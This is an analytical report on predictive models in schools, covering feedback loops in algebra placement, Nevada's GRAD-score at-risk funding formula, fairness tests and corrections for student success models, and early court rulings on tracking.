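In the first cohort, 80 of A's students pass. B's students take ordinary math, so they have no algebra results. The model looks perfect when the district checks it, because it predicted that 80 percent of the students in algebra would pass, and 80 percent did. The new training data contain 200 results from A but only the original 100 from B.

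Before the second cohort, B hires a qualified teacher. Now 80 of its 100 students would pass, but the model cannot learn this.

| | First cohort | Second cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified algebra teacher at B | No | Yes |
| Students at B who would pass | 50 | 80 |
| Model's prediction for B | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| Students from B placed in algebra | 0 | 0 |
| New algebra results from B | 0 | 0 |

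In the first cohort, the district keeps 50 students out of algebra who would have passed it. In the second, the number of these mistakes rises to 80 because the school has improved.

The result also depends on how the district handles missing outcomes. If it trains the model to predict who completes algebra by the end of eighth grade, every student who did not take the course counts as a failure. B's recorded success rate then falls from 50 percent (50 of 100) to 25 percent (50 of 200) after the first cohort and 17 percent (50 of 300) after the second. The model's prediction falls to match, even though B's teaching has improved.

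A district could instead discard old records, as Wisconsin did. Without B's old results, the model would have to base its predictions for B's students on results at A, and would give them an 80 percent chance. That prediction would be correct with the new teacher, but it would be the same if B had never hired one.

To find out what has changed, the district could admit 20 randomly chosen students from B in the second cohort. About 16 would pass. If the true pass rate were still 50 percent, a result at least that good would occur only about 0.6 percent of the time, so even this small sample would be strong evidence of improvement. But if the district added the 20 new results to the 100 old ones, B's pass rate would rise only to 66 out of 120, or 55 percent, which is still below the cut-off. The district would also have to give recent results more weight or include the new teacher as an input.

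Real districts are seldom this strict. Some students get into a course despite a low score, as in Wake County, and others take algebra a year later. Their results give the model some information, though these students may not be typical.

A district can also change its data by changing its rules. San Francisco reported that far fewer students had to repeat algebra after it stopped offering the course in eighth grade. But Education Next's *San Francisco’s Detracking Experiment* cites a parent group's finding that the decline came after the district stopped requiring students to pass an end-of-course exam. A model trained on repeat rates from before and after this change would treat the easier standard as better learning.

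### Which links researchers have measured

Researchers have measured most of the steps in the loop separately, some of them in only one place:

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| School resources change students' records | Measured in studies of teachers and of court-ordered funding |
| Scores change placements | Measured in Wake County and at seven New York colleges |
| Placements change later courses and test scores | Measured in Florida and the Bay Area |
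| Students rarely leave a low track | Measured in one Bay Area district |
| A low score makes staff expect less or help less | Inferred, mainly from studies of teachers' expectations |
| Missing results make the next model worse | Measured at one college, with a large effect in English and almost none in math |
| Inequality grows each time a district retrains its model | Inferred |

The last link is the most important and the hardest to study. A researcher would have to follow the same placement model through several rounds of training and know how the students it kept out of a track would have done in it. None of the studies described here does both. The loop could be stronger in a district that follows the score exactly than in one that makes many exceptions.

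In a dropout warning system, the feedback loop can run in the opposite direction, because when help keeps students from dropping out, the next model predicts a lower risk for similar students. Wisconsin retrained its models every year, so this could have happened there, but only if the high-risk label led to effective help.

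## Using risk scores to divide school money

Nevada pays schools extra for students whom a model rates as unlikely to graduate on time, so a school can lose funding if a warning system makes its students less likely to drop out. According to *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator* (Tanner, Krausen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the state by the research organization WestEd, Nevada was the first state to use a machine-learning score in its funding formula. Consultants told Nevada's Commission on School Funding in December 2025 that most other states define at-risk students mainly by family poverty (Nevada Department of Education minutes, 2025).

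Nevada had good reason to change how it divided school money. Its low-income districts had nearly 35 percent less to spend per student than its wealthier ones, the largest gap of any state, according to a New York Times article in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald.

### How a score becomes money

The score comes from Infinite Campus, a company whose software every Nevada district uses to record attendance, behavior and grades. Schools normally use such scores as an early warning, Education Week (2024) reported. Nevada turns them into money in four steps:

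1. An algorithm uses about 70 facts about each student, including grades, attendance, behavior and economic stability, to predict whether she will graduate on time. It learns from earlier students with similar records. The result is her GRAD score (for "Graduation Related Analytic Data"), which runs from 50 to 150. A lower score means a lower chance of graduating.
2. Around October 1, the state finds the cut-off for the lowest fifth of scores statewide. The Nevada Independent reported a cut-off of 72.
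3. The state counts the students in each district at or below the cut-off. It leaves out English learners and students in special education, because Nevada funds each student only in the highest-paying category she qualifies for.
4. The following year, each student counted brings in an extra 0.35 times the base amount that the state pays for every student. In fiscal 2025 the base was $9,414, so the extra payment was about $3,294.

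A student with a score of 72 brings in $3,294 and a student with 73 brings in nothing, although their chances of graduating are almost the same.

The same low prediction has very different consequences under other rules:

| Use of the score | Result of a low score | If the score is too low | If the score is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course placement | The student stays in the ordinary class | She misses a course she would have passed | She enters a course and fails it |
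| Dropout warning | A counselor looks at her case | She gets unneeded attention and perhaps a stigma | Nobody notices that she is in trouble |
| School funding | Her school gets $3,294 | The school gets money for a student who would have graduated anyway | The school gets nothing extra for a student who needs help |

School B, the invented school, has no qualified algebra teacher, and the placement rule kept all 100 of its students out of algebra. If a state instead applied Nevada's funding rule and all 100 students fell into the lowest fifth, the school would get about $329,400 a year, which should be more than enough to hire a qualified algebra teacher.

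### Fewer students with more money for each

Nevada Revised Statutes' *NRS 387.1211* (2022) defined an at-risk student as one eligible for free or reduced-price lunch, unless the State Board of Education chose another measure. The current *NRS 387.1211* limits the term to the fifth of students who most need additional help to graduate. The State Board still chooses how to measure that need.

The Nevada Independent reported that the change cut the number of students counted as at-risk from more than 240,000 to about 63,000. The Nevada Department of Education's count from before the change is even higher. The table combines the department's figures with 2025–26 figures from *Updates from Enrollment Trends and Weighted Funding Work Groups* (Brown and Tonking, 2026), a presentation by two of the Commission's consultants.

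| School year | Measure | Students funded | Total | Average per student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | Lunch eligibility | 271,618 | $66.9 million | $246 |
| 2023–24 | GRAD score | 63,049 | $197.8 million | $3,138 |
| 2024–25 | GRAD score | 60,727 | $200.1 million | $3,294 |
| 2025–26 | GRAD score | 50,970 | $168.3 million | $3,301 |

The payment per student rose nearly thirteenfold in the first year, partly because the score identified fewer students and partly because the state tripled the total. If the state had divided the 2023–24 money among all 271,618 students in the earlier count, schools would have received about $728 for each. Schools gained less than these totals suggest, because the payments were supposed to replace an older grant for struggling students.

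Some schools with many poor students lost all their at-risk money, while others gained a great deal. These four are charter schools:

| School | Students funded, 2022–23 | Money, 2022–23 | Students funded, 2024–25 | Money, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplus Academy | 628 | $151,400 | 0 | $0 |
| Nevada State High School | 277 | $66,780 | 0 | $0 |
| Equipo Academy | 551 | $132,836 | 9 | $29,654 |
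| Democracy Prep | 971 | $234,091 | 496 | $1,634,264 |

The figures don't show whether Amplus's students needed less help or were already getting it. *Hope for Systemic Support for At-Risk Students Reduced to Triage*, published by the advocacy group Educate Nevada Now in May 2026, gives an example of the second possibility. A principal told the group about a homeless student whom the school had worked hard to keep on track, and who did not qualify. Coston and colleagues described this problem, in which the help a student already gets makes the student's risk look low.

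### Who gets a low score

Tanner and colleagues found that the score put 46 percent of Nevada's Black students in the at-risk group, compared with 23 percent of Hispanic students, 9 percent of White students and 4 percent of Asian students. The group also included 24 percent of boys and 17 percent of girls. In Wisconsin, a similar racial difference meant that more Black students were labeled high-risk. In Nevada, the difference also directs more money to the schools that Black students attend, unless those students already bring in money as English learners or through special education.

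The at-risk group overlaps considerably with groups that other states use to distribute money:

| | Share of at-risk students | Share of all students |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible for free or reduced-price lunch | 96 percent | 82 percent |
| Directly certified | 74 percent | 42 percent |
| English learners | 21 percent | 14 percent |
| In special education | 20 percent | 13 percent |

*Directly certified* students automatically qualify for free or reduced-price lunch because their families receive public assistance such as food stamps or Medicaid.

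Tanner and colleagues argue that the score directs money more precisely than these broad categories do. Because 82 percent of students are eligible for subsidized lunch, eligibility hardly separates students who need extra help from those who don't. The score can identify a student who is both in foster care and failing her classes, while a payment for every foster child would provide the same amount for each. This argument is strong if money is scarce and the predictions are accurate.

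The overlap doesn't show that the predictions are accurate, though Tanner and colleagues say it gives the score some "face validity". The algorithm uses academic performance and economic stability as inputs, so students with low scores will naturally often be poor and do badly on state tests. A crude index that added up poverty and low grades would overlap with the same groups. To validate the score, researchers would need to compare it with who later graduated, as Perdomo and colleagues did in Wisconsin. Students who were in eleventh or twelfth grade in fall 2022 were due to graduate by spring 2024, so the state could already make this comparison for them, but the WestEd study did not include it.

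At-risk students are concentrated in schools with Nevada's lowest rating, one star out of five. In 2023–24, these schools had 39 percent of the at-risk students and 23 percent of all students. Giving the money only to one-star schools would be a simple version of the school-level targeting that Perdomo and colleagues favored, but it would miss the other 61 percent of at-risk students.

Some evidence suggests that helping whole schools works. One-star schools get extra support, so Tanner and colleagues compared schools just below the two-star cutoff with schools just above it. In Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, the one-star rating and its accompanying support raised math scores by 0.33 standard deviations, according to the Commission on School Funding's *Meeting Minutes Summary* (2025). At-risk students gained somewhat less than their schoolmates. The result doesn't show what the at-risk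 money achieves, because it measures the effect of support for one-star schools, but it suggests that the students with the lowest predicted chances won't always gain the most from a given kind of help.

### Students who move out of the lowest fifth

Nevada counted 63,047 at-risk students in 2022–23. A year later, 47 percent of them were no longer in the funded group. Of the original students, 27 percent left the group because their GRAD scores changed, 17 percent had left Nevada's public schools, and 3 percent were now funded as English learners or special education students. Other students replaced most of them, so the statewide total fell by only 3.6 percent. If Nevada had used direct certification, 28 percent would have left the group, including 12 percent because their families were no longer certified.

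Educate Nevada Now calls this "punishing success", because a student can lose her funding just as the extra help starts to work. School B would have this problem once its new teacher had raised the students' prospects. Some of them would move out of the lowest fifth, and the school might no longer be able to afford the teacher.

But some of the 27 percent lost their funding for reasons other than doing better. Scores near the cut-off can move above it by chance. The qualifying group is also always a fifth of all students, so a student can leave it without improving if others fall behind her. If every student in the state improved equally, the same fifth would still qualify. The turnover figures don't separate these causes, so they can't be used to tell how often schools lose money because their students improved.

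Turnover matters less to a district if about as many students enter the group as leave it. In Clark County, the group shrank by 49 students out of 53,670. In Washoe County, which includes Reno, it shrank by 36 percent, but would have shrunk by 7 percent if the state had used direct certification. Washoe's at-risk money dropped from $15.4 million in 2023–24 to $10.4 million the next year. Brown and Tonking's figures imply that its number of funded students then rose from 3,147 to about 4,500. A district can't easily hire permanent staff with money that changes this much.

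Clark County lost about $36 million in 2025–26, according to Educate Nevada Now, which blames the formula for suddenly making thousands of students ineligible. Judging by the state's figures, the main cause was probably instead that more students in the lowest fifth were also English learners or in special education. This reduced the share of the lowest fifth for whom schools received at-risk money from 64 to 53 percent, while the number of students in that fifth hardly changed, going from 94,673 to 95,477. Many of the students who were no longer funded as at-risk were therefore probably still in the lowest fifth.

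Nevada could pay for every category a student belongs to, as most states with such formulas do. Brown and Tonking estimate that this would cost another $146.9 million for at-risk students alone. Without new money, the at-risk payment would have to fall from $3,301 to $1,762 per student. In February 2026, the Commission supported in principle a narrower version that left out special education and depended on more state funding.

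Direct certification, which Educate Nevada Now prefers, would be more stable in most districts but would provide less money per student. It would cover about 150,000 students by WestEd's count, or 90,000 to 100,000 by Educate Nevada Now's. Divided among them, the 2024–25 total would be about $1,300 to $2,200 per student. About a quarter of the at-risk students are not directly certified and would no longer qualify.

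### A formula that schools can't see

Infinite Campus does not publish its algorithm. The Nevada Independent reported that principals did not know which factors it used, and a state lawmaker has questioned its secrecy, according to Great Basin Sun's *Lawmaker questions why state is using secret algorithm*. A principal who doesn't know why a student scored 73 instead of 72 can't tell whether a mistake in the student's record cost the school $3,294.

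Secrecy also makes it hard to judge whether the inputs are acceptable. After hearing that boys were more likely than girls to be at risk, members of the Commission discussed the legal and ethical problems of using gender in the algorithm. If gender lowers boys' scores, a school could receive nothing for a girl and the full payment for a boy with an otherwise identical record.

Publishing the formula would let schools see which entries bring in money, and they might then record more absences or lower grades. But a state that divides about $200 million by a formula should be able to explain the result to the schools that lose, whatever disclosure rules require. The Commission has asked for work on an index that would use fewer variables than the score and be nearly as accurate.

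### The review of the definition

In March 2024, the Commission voted to remove the one-fifth limit from the law and let the State Board set the number of at-risk students every two years. That December, the State Board asked for the analysis that became the WestEd study. In 2025, a new law, SB 460, required the Commission to review the at-risk definition as well. A State Board subcommittee planned to have a revised definition ready for fiscal 2027, according to an agenda from the Nevada State Board of Education (2025).

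The subcommittee considered replacing the score with a mix of direct certification and test results. It looked at four versions in August 2025 but took no formal action, according to the Nevada State Board of Education's *Summary Minutes of the Board Meeting* (2025). Test results are easier to explain than the GRAD score, but kindergartners and some high school students don't take the state tests. In October, members disagreed about whether "quintile" meant a fifth of all students or the lowest fifth of test scores. A state lawyer advised them that the law gave them discretion over the criteria.

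In *Recommendations for Weighted Student Count Approaches* (March 2026), Brown and Tonking asked whether such a narrow definition naturally produces large yearly changes, and whether students who leave the group need continued support to keep their gains. They recommended keeping the previous year's count. In April, the Commission on School Funding instead voted to use the current year's count (*Meeting Minutes*, 2026). This would match the money more closely to the students now in each school, but it wouldn't reduce turnover.

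As of May 2026, the review had not produced a new definition, the one-fifth limit was still in the law, and the Commission on School Funding was considering a bill to remove it, according to its *Bill Draft Request* (2026). In July, the Commission was still examining the stability of at-risk funding. The State Board can replace the GRAD score on its own, but only the legislature can remove the one-fifth limit, and its next regular session is in 2027.

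## Fairness tests and corrections, and what they can detect

Nevada's schools can't see the formula behind the GRAD score, but anyone with the scores and the students' later results could check how it treats different groups. Fairness tests compare groups of students by how often a model is right about them, what kinds of mistakes it makes, or how many of them it selects. These tests can uncover real problems, but most of them measure the model against the recorded results, so they can't detect unequal teaching that has already affected those results.

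### Four tests on two schools

In the two-school example, the cut-off of 0.7 admits everyone at School A, where the scores are 0.8, and no one at School B, where they are 0.5. The district has algebra results for all 200 past students, so it can run the most common fairness tests.

| Test | What it compares | School A | School B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Predicted and actual pass rates | 80 and 80 percent | 50 and 50 percent | Passes |
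| Equal true-positive rates | Students who passed and whom the rule admits | 80 of 80 | 0 of 50 | Fails |
| Equal false-positive rates | Students who failed and whom the rule admits | 20 of 20 | 0 of 50 | Fails |
| Statistical parity | All students whom the rule admits | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | Fails |

The true-positive test detects a problem but understates it, because it counts only the 50 students at B who passed without a qualified teacher, not the 80 who could have passed with one.

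A perfectly accurate model would pass every test in the table except statistical parity, but the problem would remain. The district would admit the 80 students at A and the 50 at B who would pass, and nobody who would fail. Those unequal numbers violate statistical parity, but the true-positive rate would be 100 percent at both schools and the false-positive rate zero, which together satisfy a standard called *equalized odds*. Another 30 students at B would still miss algebra because their school had no qualified teacher. Measured against the 80 students at B who could have passed, the school's true-positive rate would be 62.5 percent.

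Statistical parity ignores which students get the places. A district could satisfy it by choosing the most promising students at school A and random students at school B.

### What the tests assume about the records

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, explain why the tests disagree. They separate the quality that a decision-maker cares about, such as readiness for algebra, from the measurements in the records, such as test scores. Nobody can observe the quality directly, so every fairness test needs an assumption about how the two are related. Friedler and colleagues describe two:

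- *What you see is what you get*: the records measure the quality accurately, so a recorded difference between groups is a real one.
- *We're all equal*: the groups don't differ in the quality, so any recorded difference comes from unequal treatment or faulty measurement.

Equalized odds fits the first assumption and statistical parity the second. Yeom and Tschantz showed in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) that if a district uses equalized odds when the groups are in fact equally able, its decisions can widen the gap between them.

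In the two-school example, the students are equally prepared, so the "we're all equal" assumption is true of their preparation. Their records also correctly show how many pass with the teachers they have, so "what you see is what you get" is true of their pass rates. The district therefore has to decide whether it wants to measure preparation or pass rates under current teachers before it chooses a test.

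Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, call tests of the first kind "bias preserving" because a model can pass them by reproducing the inequality in its data. They recommend "bias transforming" tests instead, which a model can fail even if all its predictions are correct. The goal is what lawyers call substantive equality, in which people compete from the same starting point, for example because they had equal access to education.

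Dunkelau and Duong (2022), in *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction*, defend equalized odds for systems that offer students help. They accept that grading can be biased, but argue that a student with low grades is still less likely to reach the average she needs to graduate, and that a warning system should reflect this. Struggling students want to be flagged and students who are doing well don't, so accurate predictions benefit both. If a disadvantaged group has more struggling students, it gets more help.

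This is a good argument for dropout warnings, but it doesn't apply to course placement, where an accurate prediction of failure keeps a student out of the class.

### Audits of college success models

Most fairness audits have focused on colleges. In *Inside the Black Box*, Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2023) trained models on data from a national survey that followed American tenth graders from 2002. The models predicted which of the students who attended a four-year college would earn a bachelor's degree within eight years of finishing high school. The inputs were typical of such models and included race, family background, grades, and the share of poor students at each student's high school. The table gives the results of one type of model, in percent.

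| | White | Asian | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earned a degree | 72 | 73 | 56 | 63 |
| Predicted to earn one | 84 | 89 | 60 | 61 |
| Graduates wrongly predicted not to graduate | 12 | 6 | 19 | 21 |
| Non-graduates wrongly predicted to graduate | 65 | 73 | 33 | 28 |

Gándara and colleagues conclude that the models are less accurate for Black and Hispanic students. These figures suggest a slightly different conclusion, that the model was right about roughly three quarters of the students in every group but made different kinds of mistakes. It wrongly predicted degrees far more often for White and Asian students than for Black and Hispanic students. It also exaggerated the differences between groups. The gap between White and Hispanic students was 9 points in actual degrees and 23 points in predicted ones.

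Gándara and colleagues point out that Black and Hispanic students would lose places in admissions because of these mistakes but could get extra help in a support program.

In *Are Algorithms Biased in Education?*, Bird, Castleman and Song (2023) built two models for Virginia's community colleges, neither of which used race. One predicted whether students would complete a course with a C or better, and the other whether they would earn a degree or certificate within six years. Among students in the lowest 30 percent of scores from the course model, 53.8 percent of White students completed the course, compared with 47.2 percent of Black students. A college that gave extra help to everyone below this cut-off would therefore have helped some White students while passing over Black students at equal or greater risk, much as in Wisconsin. If it had helped only the lowest tenth, correcting the imbalance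 would have meant choosing 23 percent more Black students and 14 percent fewer White students.

Judged by error rates, however, the model favored Black students who needed help. It correctly flagged 52 percent of the White students who didn't complete a course, and the share was about 15 percent higher for Black students. Bird and colleagues trust calibration more in this case because it shows who gets the last places in a support program. That seems right to me. If a college used the same scores to fill an honors program, the effect would be reversed, and Black students near the cut-off would get in with a somewhat lower chance of success than White students.

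The size of the imbalance also depended on the cut-off. In the version Bird and colleagues published in 2025, the imbalance in the degree model was more than five times as large when a college targeted the lowest tenth of students as when it targeted the lowest half. In the course model, the imbalance was larger when a college targeted the lowest half.

Danish data show the same conflict between tests. Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues predicted which applicants to higher education would complete their programs in *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy* (2025). They found no significant violation of a calibration-type test for sex, family status or being native to Denmark. But for nearly all of these attributes, the models had unequal error rates and gave the groups different average scores.

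Nielsen and colleagues also compared the models with Denmark's existing methods, which rank applicants by grade average or, for those who ask, by human assessment. They used ABROCA, which measures how much better a model ranks the members of one group than those of another. By this measure, most models were about as fair as the existing rankings, and they predicted completion better. If each program had used a model instead of grade average to reject its lowest-ranked tenth of students, the rejected students' completion rate would have been at least 9.8 percentage points lower. However, ABROCA would not detect a problem in the two-school example, because every student at a school has the same score, so the model ranks students no better than chance within both schools.

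A fairness audit of one system is weak evidence about another. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) tested models that estimate what students know from their answers to online exercises. On one platform, Eedi, every model was less accurate for students eligible for free school meals, while differences by gender were negligible. Elsewhere, the same type of model could be biased by gender.

### Removing race or school from the inputs

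The simplest correction is to delete an input such as race, but this does not guarantee fairness. The Virginia models did not use race and still had a calibration gap. When Bird and colleagues added race to the course model, the gap shrank. When they added it to the degree model, the gap grew slightly, and using separate models for Black and White students made it much larger. Overall accuracy hardly changed in either case.

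The difference probably arose because race was predictive in only one of the models. Among students with otherwise similar records, Black students were clearly less likely to complete a course, so a model that ignored race overestimated their chances. There was almost no such gap for degrees.

*Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?* (Yu, Lee and Kizilcec, 2021) used data on 93,457 students to compare dropout models with and without gender, minority status, financial need, and whether a student was the first in the family to attend college. Including these attributes did not affect accuracy and made the predictions only marginally fairer. As in the two-school example, other inputs can carry much of the omitted information. Brookings' *Using AI to predict student success in higher education* mentions school district and neighborhood as stand-ins for race.

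Deleting information about a student's school has the same limit and can also make a model less useful for deciding where to send help. Replacing old information with new may work better. In Virginia, the calibration gap was more than twice as large for first-term students as for returning students, whose college records gave the model more information. Glandorf, Lee and colleagues studied 33,133 students at the University of California, Irvine, in *Temporal and Between-Group Variability in College Dropout Prediction* (2024). They found that high school performance and demographics soon mattered less than college grades, which predicted dropout especially well for students from disadvantaged backgrounds.

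A college could therefore rely less on its first predictions and revise them after a term. By then, though, some students will already be in the wrong course or will have left.

### Correcting the model or its predictions

Instead of deleting inputs, developers can change how a model learns. Gándara and colleagues tried four methods:

- *Reweighting* gives more influence to past students from disadvantaged groups who succeeded. It made little difference.
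- A *disparate impact remover* adjusts the other inputs so that they reveal less about a student's race. It helped, especially for Black students.
- *Exponentiated gradient reduction* trains the model repeatedly under a fairness constraint. It reduced bias the most.
- A *meta fair classifier* also trains the model to meet chosen fairness standards. It made error rates more equal but didn't bring the groups' predicted success rates closer together.

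None of them removed the disparities. The first three lowered accuracy by only one or two points. The fourth apparently raised it by 10 to 17 points. This is surprising because a constraint normally makes a model less accurate, and I would want to see the result repeated before relying on it.

A college that buys its predictive model from a company usually can't retrain it and can only adjust its predictions. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six such adjustments using 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario, Canada. They couldn't access the inner workings of the company's model, so they built a similar one and treated it as a black box.

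Two of the adjustments widened the gap in predictions between international and domestic students when they should have narrowed it. International students already had more favorable predictions. But there were fewer of them, and both methods, as McConvey and colleagues set them up, treated the smaller group as the disadvantaged one.

| Adjustment | International students predicted to succeed | Domestic students predicted to succeed | Struggling international students whom the system missed |
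|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6 percent | 75.6 percent | 56 percent |
| Changing predictions near the cut-off | 92.1 percent | 71.3 percent | 58 percent |
| Replacing predictions that look biased | 95.6 percent | 75.6 percent | 77 percent |

The first method narrowed the gap when the researchers identified the disadvantaged group by its results instead of its size. A college could therefore have avoided the failure, but only if it had noticed that the method was failing.

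Another adjustment cut the gap between women and men in predicted success from 10.8 to 4.9 points by predicting success for nearly everyone. As a result, the share of struggling students the system missed rose from 56 to 84 percent among women and from 41 to 73 percent among men. A sixth method flagged about half of all students in each group, though the college's advisers could handle only 8 to 25 percent. McConvey and colleagues call this "fairness theatre", meaning that the numbers on a dashboard converge while the errors that affect students and advisers stay the same or get worse.

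*From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) describes a study of dropout predictions for more than 52,000 learners in online courses, in which adding data from minority groups or building separate models did not reduce bias and sometimes increased it.

### Real gaps in preparation

The most serious objection to these corrections is that groups of students often differ in preparation, and a rule that ignores this will put students in courses they fail. The two-school example assumes that the students are equally prepared. Suppose instead that only 60 of B's 100 students would pass with a qualified teacher, because of weaker teaching in earlier years. Then 20 points of the 30-point gap come from preparation and 10 from this year's vacancy. If the district hired a teacher and admitted everyone at B to achieve statistical parity, 40 students would fail, twice as many as at A.

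Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri (2026), in *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It*, calculated what it costs to erase a gap from a model's predictions. For a model that can't use a student's group directly, the smallest possible increase in average squared error is

p₀ × p₁ × Δ² / R²

Here p₀ and p₁ are the two groups' shares of all students, and Δ is the gap between their average predictions in the most accurate model. R² measures how well the other inputs reveal a student's group, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). In the original two-school example, each school has half the students and the gap is 0.3. If the other inputs identify the school perfectly, the loss of accuracy is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3² / 1, or 0.0225. Giving every student a score of 0.65 causes exactly this loss, because each score is then off by 0.15.

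On real data from tutoring software, the average penalty was similar, about 0.021. Even a penalty this small matters because the errors within a group all go in the same direction. The software overestimates how well prepared students in the weaker group are, so it offers them less help, sets exercises that are too hard and ends their practice too soon.

Hounzinhin and colleagues therefore recommend leaving real gaps in the predictions and judging fairness by who gets help and whether any group ends up worse off. In their simulations, the amount of help available and the goal set for the tutor mattered more than erasing the gap. Giving extra help to the group that was behind worked as well as more elaborate rules. The students were simulated, but the advice makes sense for schools too.

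The objection is right about predictions, but it doesn't justify treating the whole recorded gap as a difference in preparation. Yeom and Tschantz allow for a case between the two extremes, in which only a share α of a recorded difference is real. In the revised example, α is two thirds, and the right score for B's students with a qualified teacher is 0.6, not 0.5 or 0.8. A real district would need good evidence about its teachers to estimate α.

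A high risk of failure is not enough to decide which class a student should take. In the Bay Area trial, many of the students placed in algebra struggled at first but still got further in math than those placed in the remedial class. Their teachers had extra support, however, and California's record with early algebra suggests that without it, the objection to placing high-risk students in algebra is often correct.

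### Local norms

A district can keep its predictions but rank students against others at the same school. Suppose a test divides each school's 100 students into a stronger and a weaker half. With a qualified teacher, 90 percent of the stronger half and 70 percent of the weaker half would pass. At B, which has no qualified teacher, 64 and 36 percent would pass. The overall pass rates are still 80 and 50 percent. The district has 100 places in algebra.

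| Rule | Places for A | Places for B | Passes if B has no qualified teacher | Passes if B has one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted chance in the district | 100 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Top half of each school | 50 | 50 | 77 | 90 |

Without a teacher at B, local norms reduce the district's passes by three, and 18 of the 50 students admitted from B fail. With a teacher there, local norms add ten passes, because B's strongest students replace A's weakest. Local norms are fairer to B, but unless the district adds places, 50 students at A lose theirs in either case, and 35 of them would have passed.

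The rule admits 45 of the 80 students at each school who could pass with a qualified teacher. Under a standard fairness test, it would wrongly appear to favor B, because the test compares admission rates among students who actually pass. While B has no teacher, those rates are 56 percent at A (45 of 80) and 64 percent at B (32 of 50).

There is good evidence that students admitted this way can benefit. The Florida district used local norms for its separate classes for high achievers, and the Black and Hispanic students who got in made large gains. Texas applies the same idea to college admissions through a 1997 law that guaranteed graduates in the top tenth of their high school class admission to the state's public universities. The economists Sandra Black, Jeffrey Denning and Jesse Rothstein found in 2023 that students from less advantaged high schools who gained access to the University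 of Texas at Austin became more likely to graduate from college. Students at richer schools who lost access were no less likely to graduate, since they generally went to other colleges.

Local norms work best where schools are segregated by income and race. In a mixed school, they don't help a poor student whose richer classmates have had tutors since first grade. They also penalize a student who moves from school B to school A, because she is now ranked against students who have had better teaching.

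### Comparing students with similar opportunities

The economist John Roemer proposed a more general comparison in his 1998 book *Equality of Opportunity*. He groups people who faced similar circumstances beyond their control into types, and measures a person's effort by their rank within their type. Opportunities are equal if people with the same rank do equally well, whatever their type.

A district could define types by family income and by how many years a student had a qualified math teacher. It would then still compare the student who moved from B to A with others who had missed out on good teaching, and it would do the same for a poor student in a mixed school. The district might admit the top third of every type, or offer those students a place with tutoring.

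The difficulty is choosing which circumstances to include. Eight yes-or-no questions about a student's background sort students into 256 types. A district with 10,000 sixth graders would average only 39 students per type, and some types would be nearly empty. With too few questions, a type mixes students who had very different opportunities. Records of who taught each student are also often incomplete.

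Rank within a type also doesn't predict how well a student will do. A student near the top of a badly taught group may have worked harder than most students at A and still not know enough to follow the lessons there. The school can use Roemer's approach to identify her as someone who deserves a chance, but it still has to find out what she needs to learn first.

### Predicted benefit and added options

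Choosing the students who would gain most from a course avoids some of this argument, because neither past success nor past disadvantage decides who gets a place. But few districts have the evidence to identify these students. If more students qualify than a district has places for, it can hold a lottery among those near the cut-off and use the results to learn who benefits. Dropout warnings need the same kind of check. Dutta recommends measuring whether flags help or harm the students who get them, and showing students the support on offer instead of a label.

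Until a district has such evidence, it can use predictions only to add options. A student whom the ordinary rule would have kept out of the harder class can get in with a high score, and no student loses a place because of a low one. Wake County's current rule for sixth graders is close to this, because a student can qualify with either a high predicted chance or a good test result.

In the seven-college experiment, an add-only rule would have kept the algorithm's higher math placements (15 percent of students) and canceled its lower ones (8 percent). But the algorithm was better than the test at choosing students, so canceling its lower placements would probably have led to more failures.

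Adding options protects students from a model that underestimates them, but it doesn't help those who miss out under every rule, as B's students might if poor teaching had also lowered their test scores. It works best with automatic enrollment, since richer parents are more likely to ask for an extra option.

### Repairing the course supply

All of these corrections distribute existing places among students. Hiring a qualified teacher for B would let 30 more of its students pass without taking a place from anyone at A. If the teacher cost $100,000 a year more than the current arrangement, each additional pass would cost about $3,300. Adjusting the model's predictions is much cheaper, but it doesn't improve the algebra teaching at B.

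Madaio and colleagues argue that fairness research encourages institutions to neglect such repairs. American test makers have compared the results of different groups for more than 60 years, and they learned to remove questions about polo and regattas. They paid less attention to what they meant by ability, or to whom a test might harm even when it worked as intended. According to Madaio and colleagues, researchers who study educational software have inherited this habit. In much of their work, they assume that the technology is beneficial and check only whether every group gets its share of the benefits.

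The two-school example supports this criticism. The district could spend a year getting its model to meet equalized odds, and school B would still have no teacher. McConvey and colleagues' study adds a practical concern, which is that a college may adjust a model's predictions because it can't change anything else.

But the tests don't have to distract from resources. Researchers found the income gap in Wake County's placements by comparing students with the same predicted chance of passing, and a new rule largely closed that gap without schools first needing better funding. A district could also include resources in its audit by reporting, for each school, how many students passed algebra, how many it would expect to pass with a qualified teacher, and how many had one. At School B, the figures would be 50, 80 and 0.

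## Legal limits and public oversight

American school districts usually do not have to publish each school's algebra results alongside its supply of qualified teachers. Federal courts came closer to requiring this kind of comparison in the 1960s and 1970s, when judges limited ability grouping because scores and grades reflected unequal schools. One judge also ordered a city to even out its spending. Much of the law behind those rulings no longer applies, and newer laws on AI only partly cover school placement.

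### Washington's tracks in court

Carl Hansen, later the superintendent of schools in Washington, D.C., introduced tracks in the city's high schools in 1956, two years after the Supreme Court ended legal segregation there. The city extended them to younger students in 1959. Each track had its own curriculum, from "Basic" at the bottom to "Honors" at the top. Schools relied heavily on aptitude tests to place students, and at least 90 percent of students stayed in their first track. Judge J. Skelly Wright of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia abolished the system in *Hobson v. Hansen* (1967).

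Wright accepted that schools may teach students of different abilities differently, but he objected that the tracks did not sort students by ability. Publishers had standardized the tests mainly on white middle-class children, and the tests measured learned verbal skills. A poor child's low score could mean little ability or little opportunity to learn, and Wright found it "virtually impossible" to tell which.

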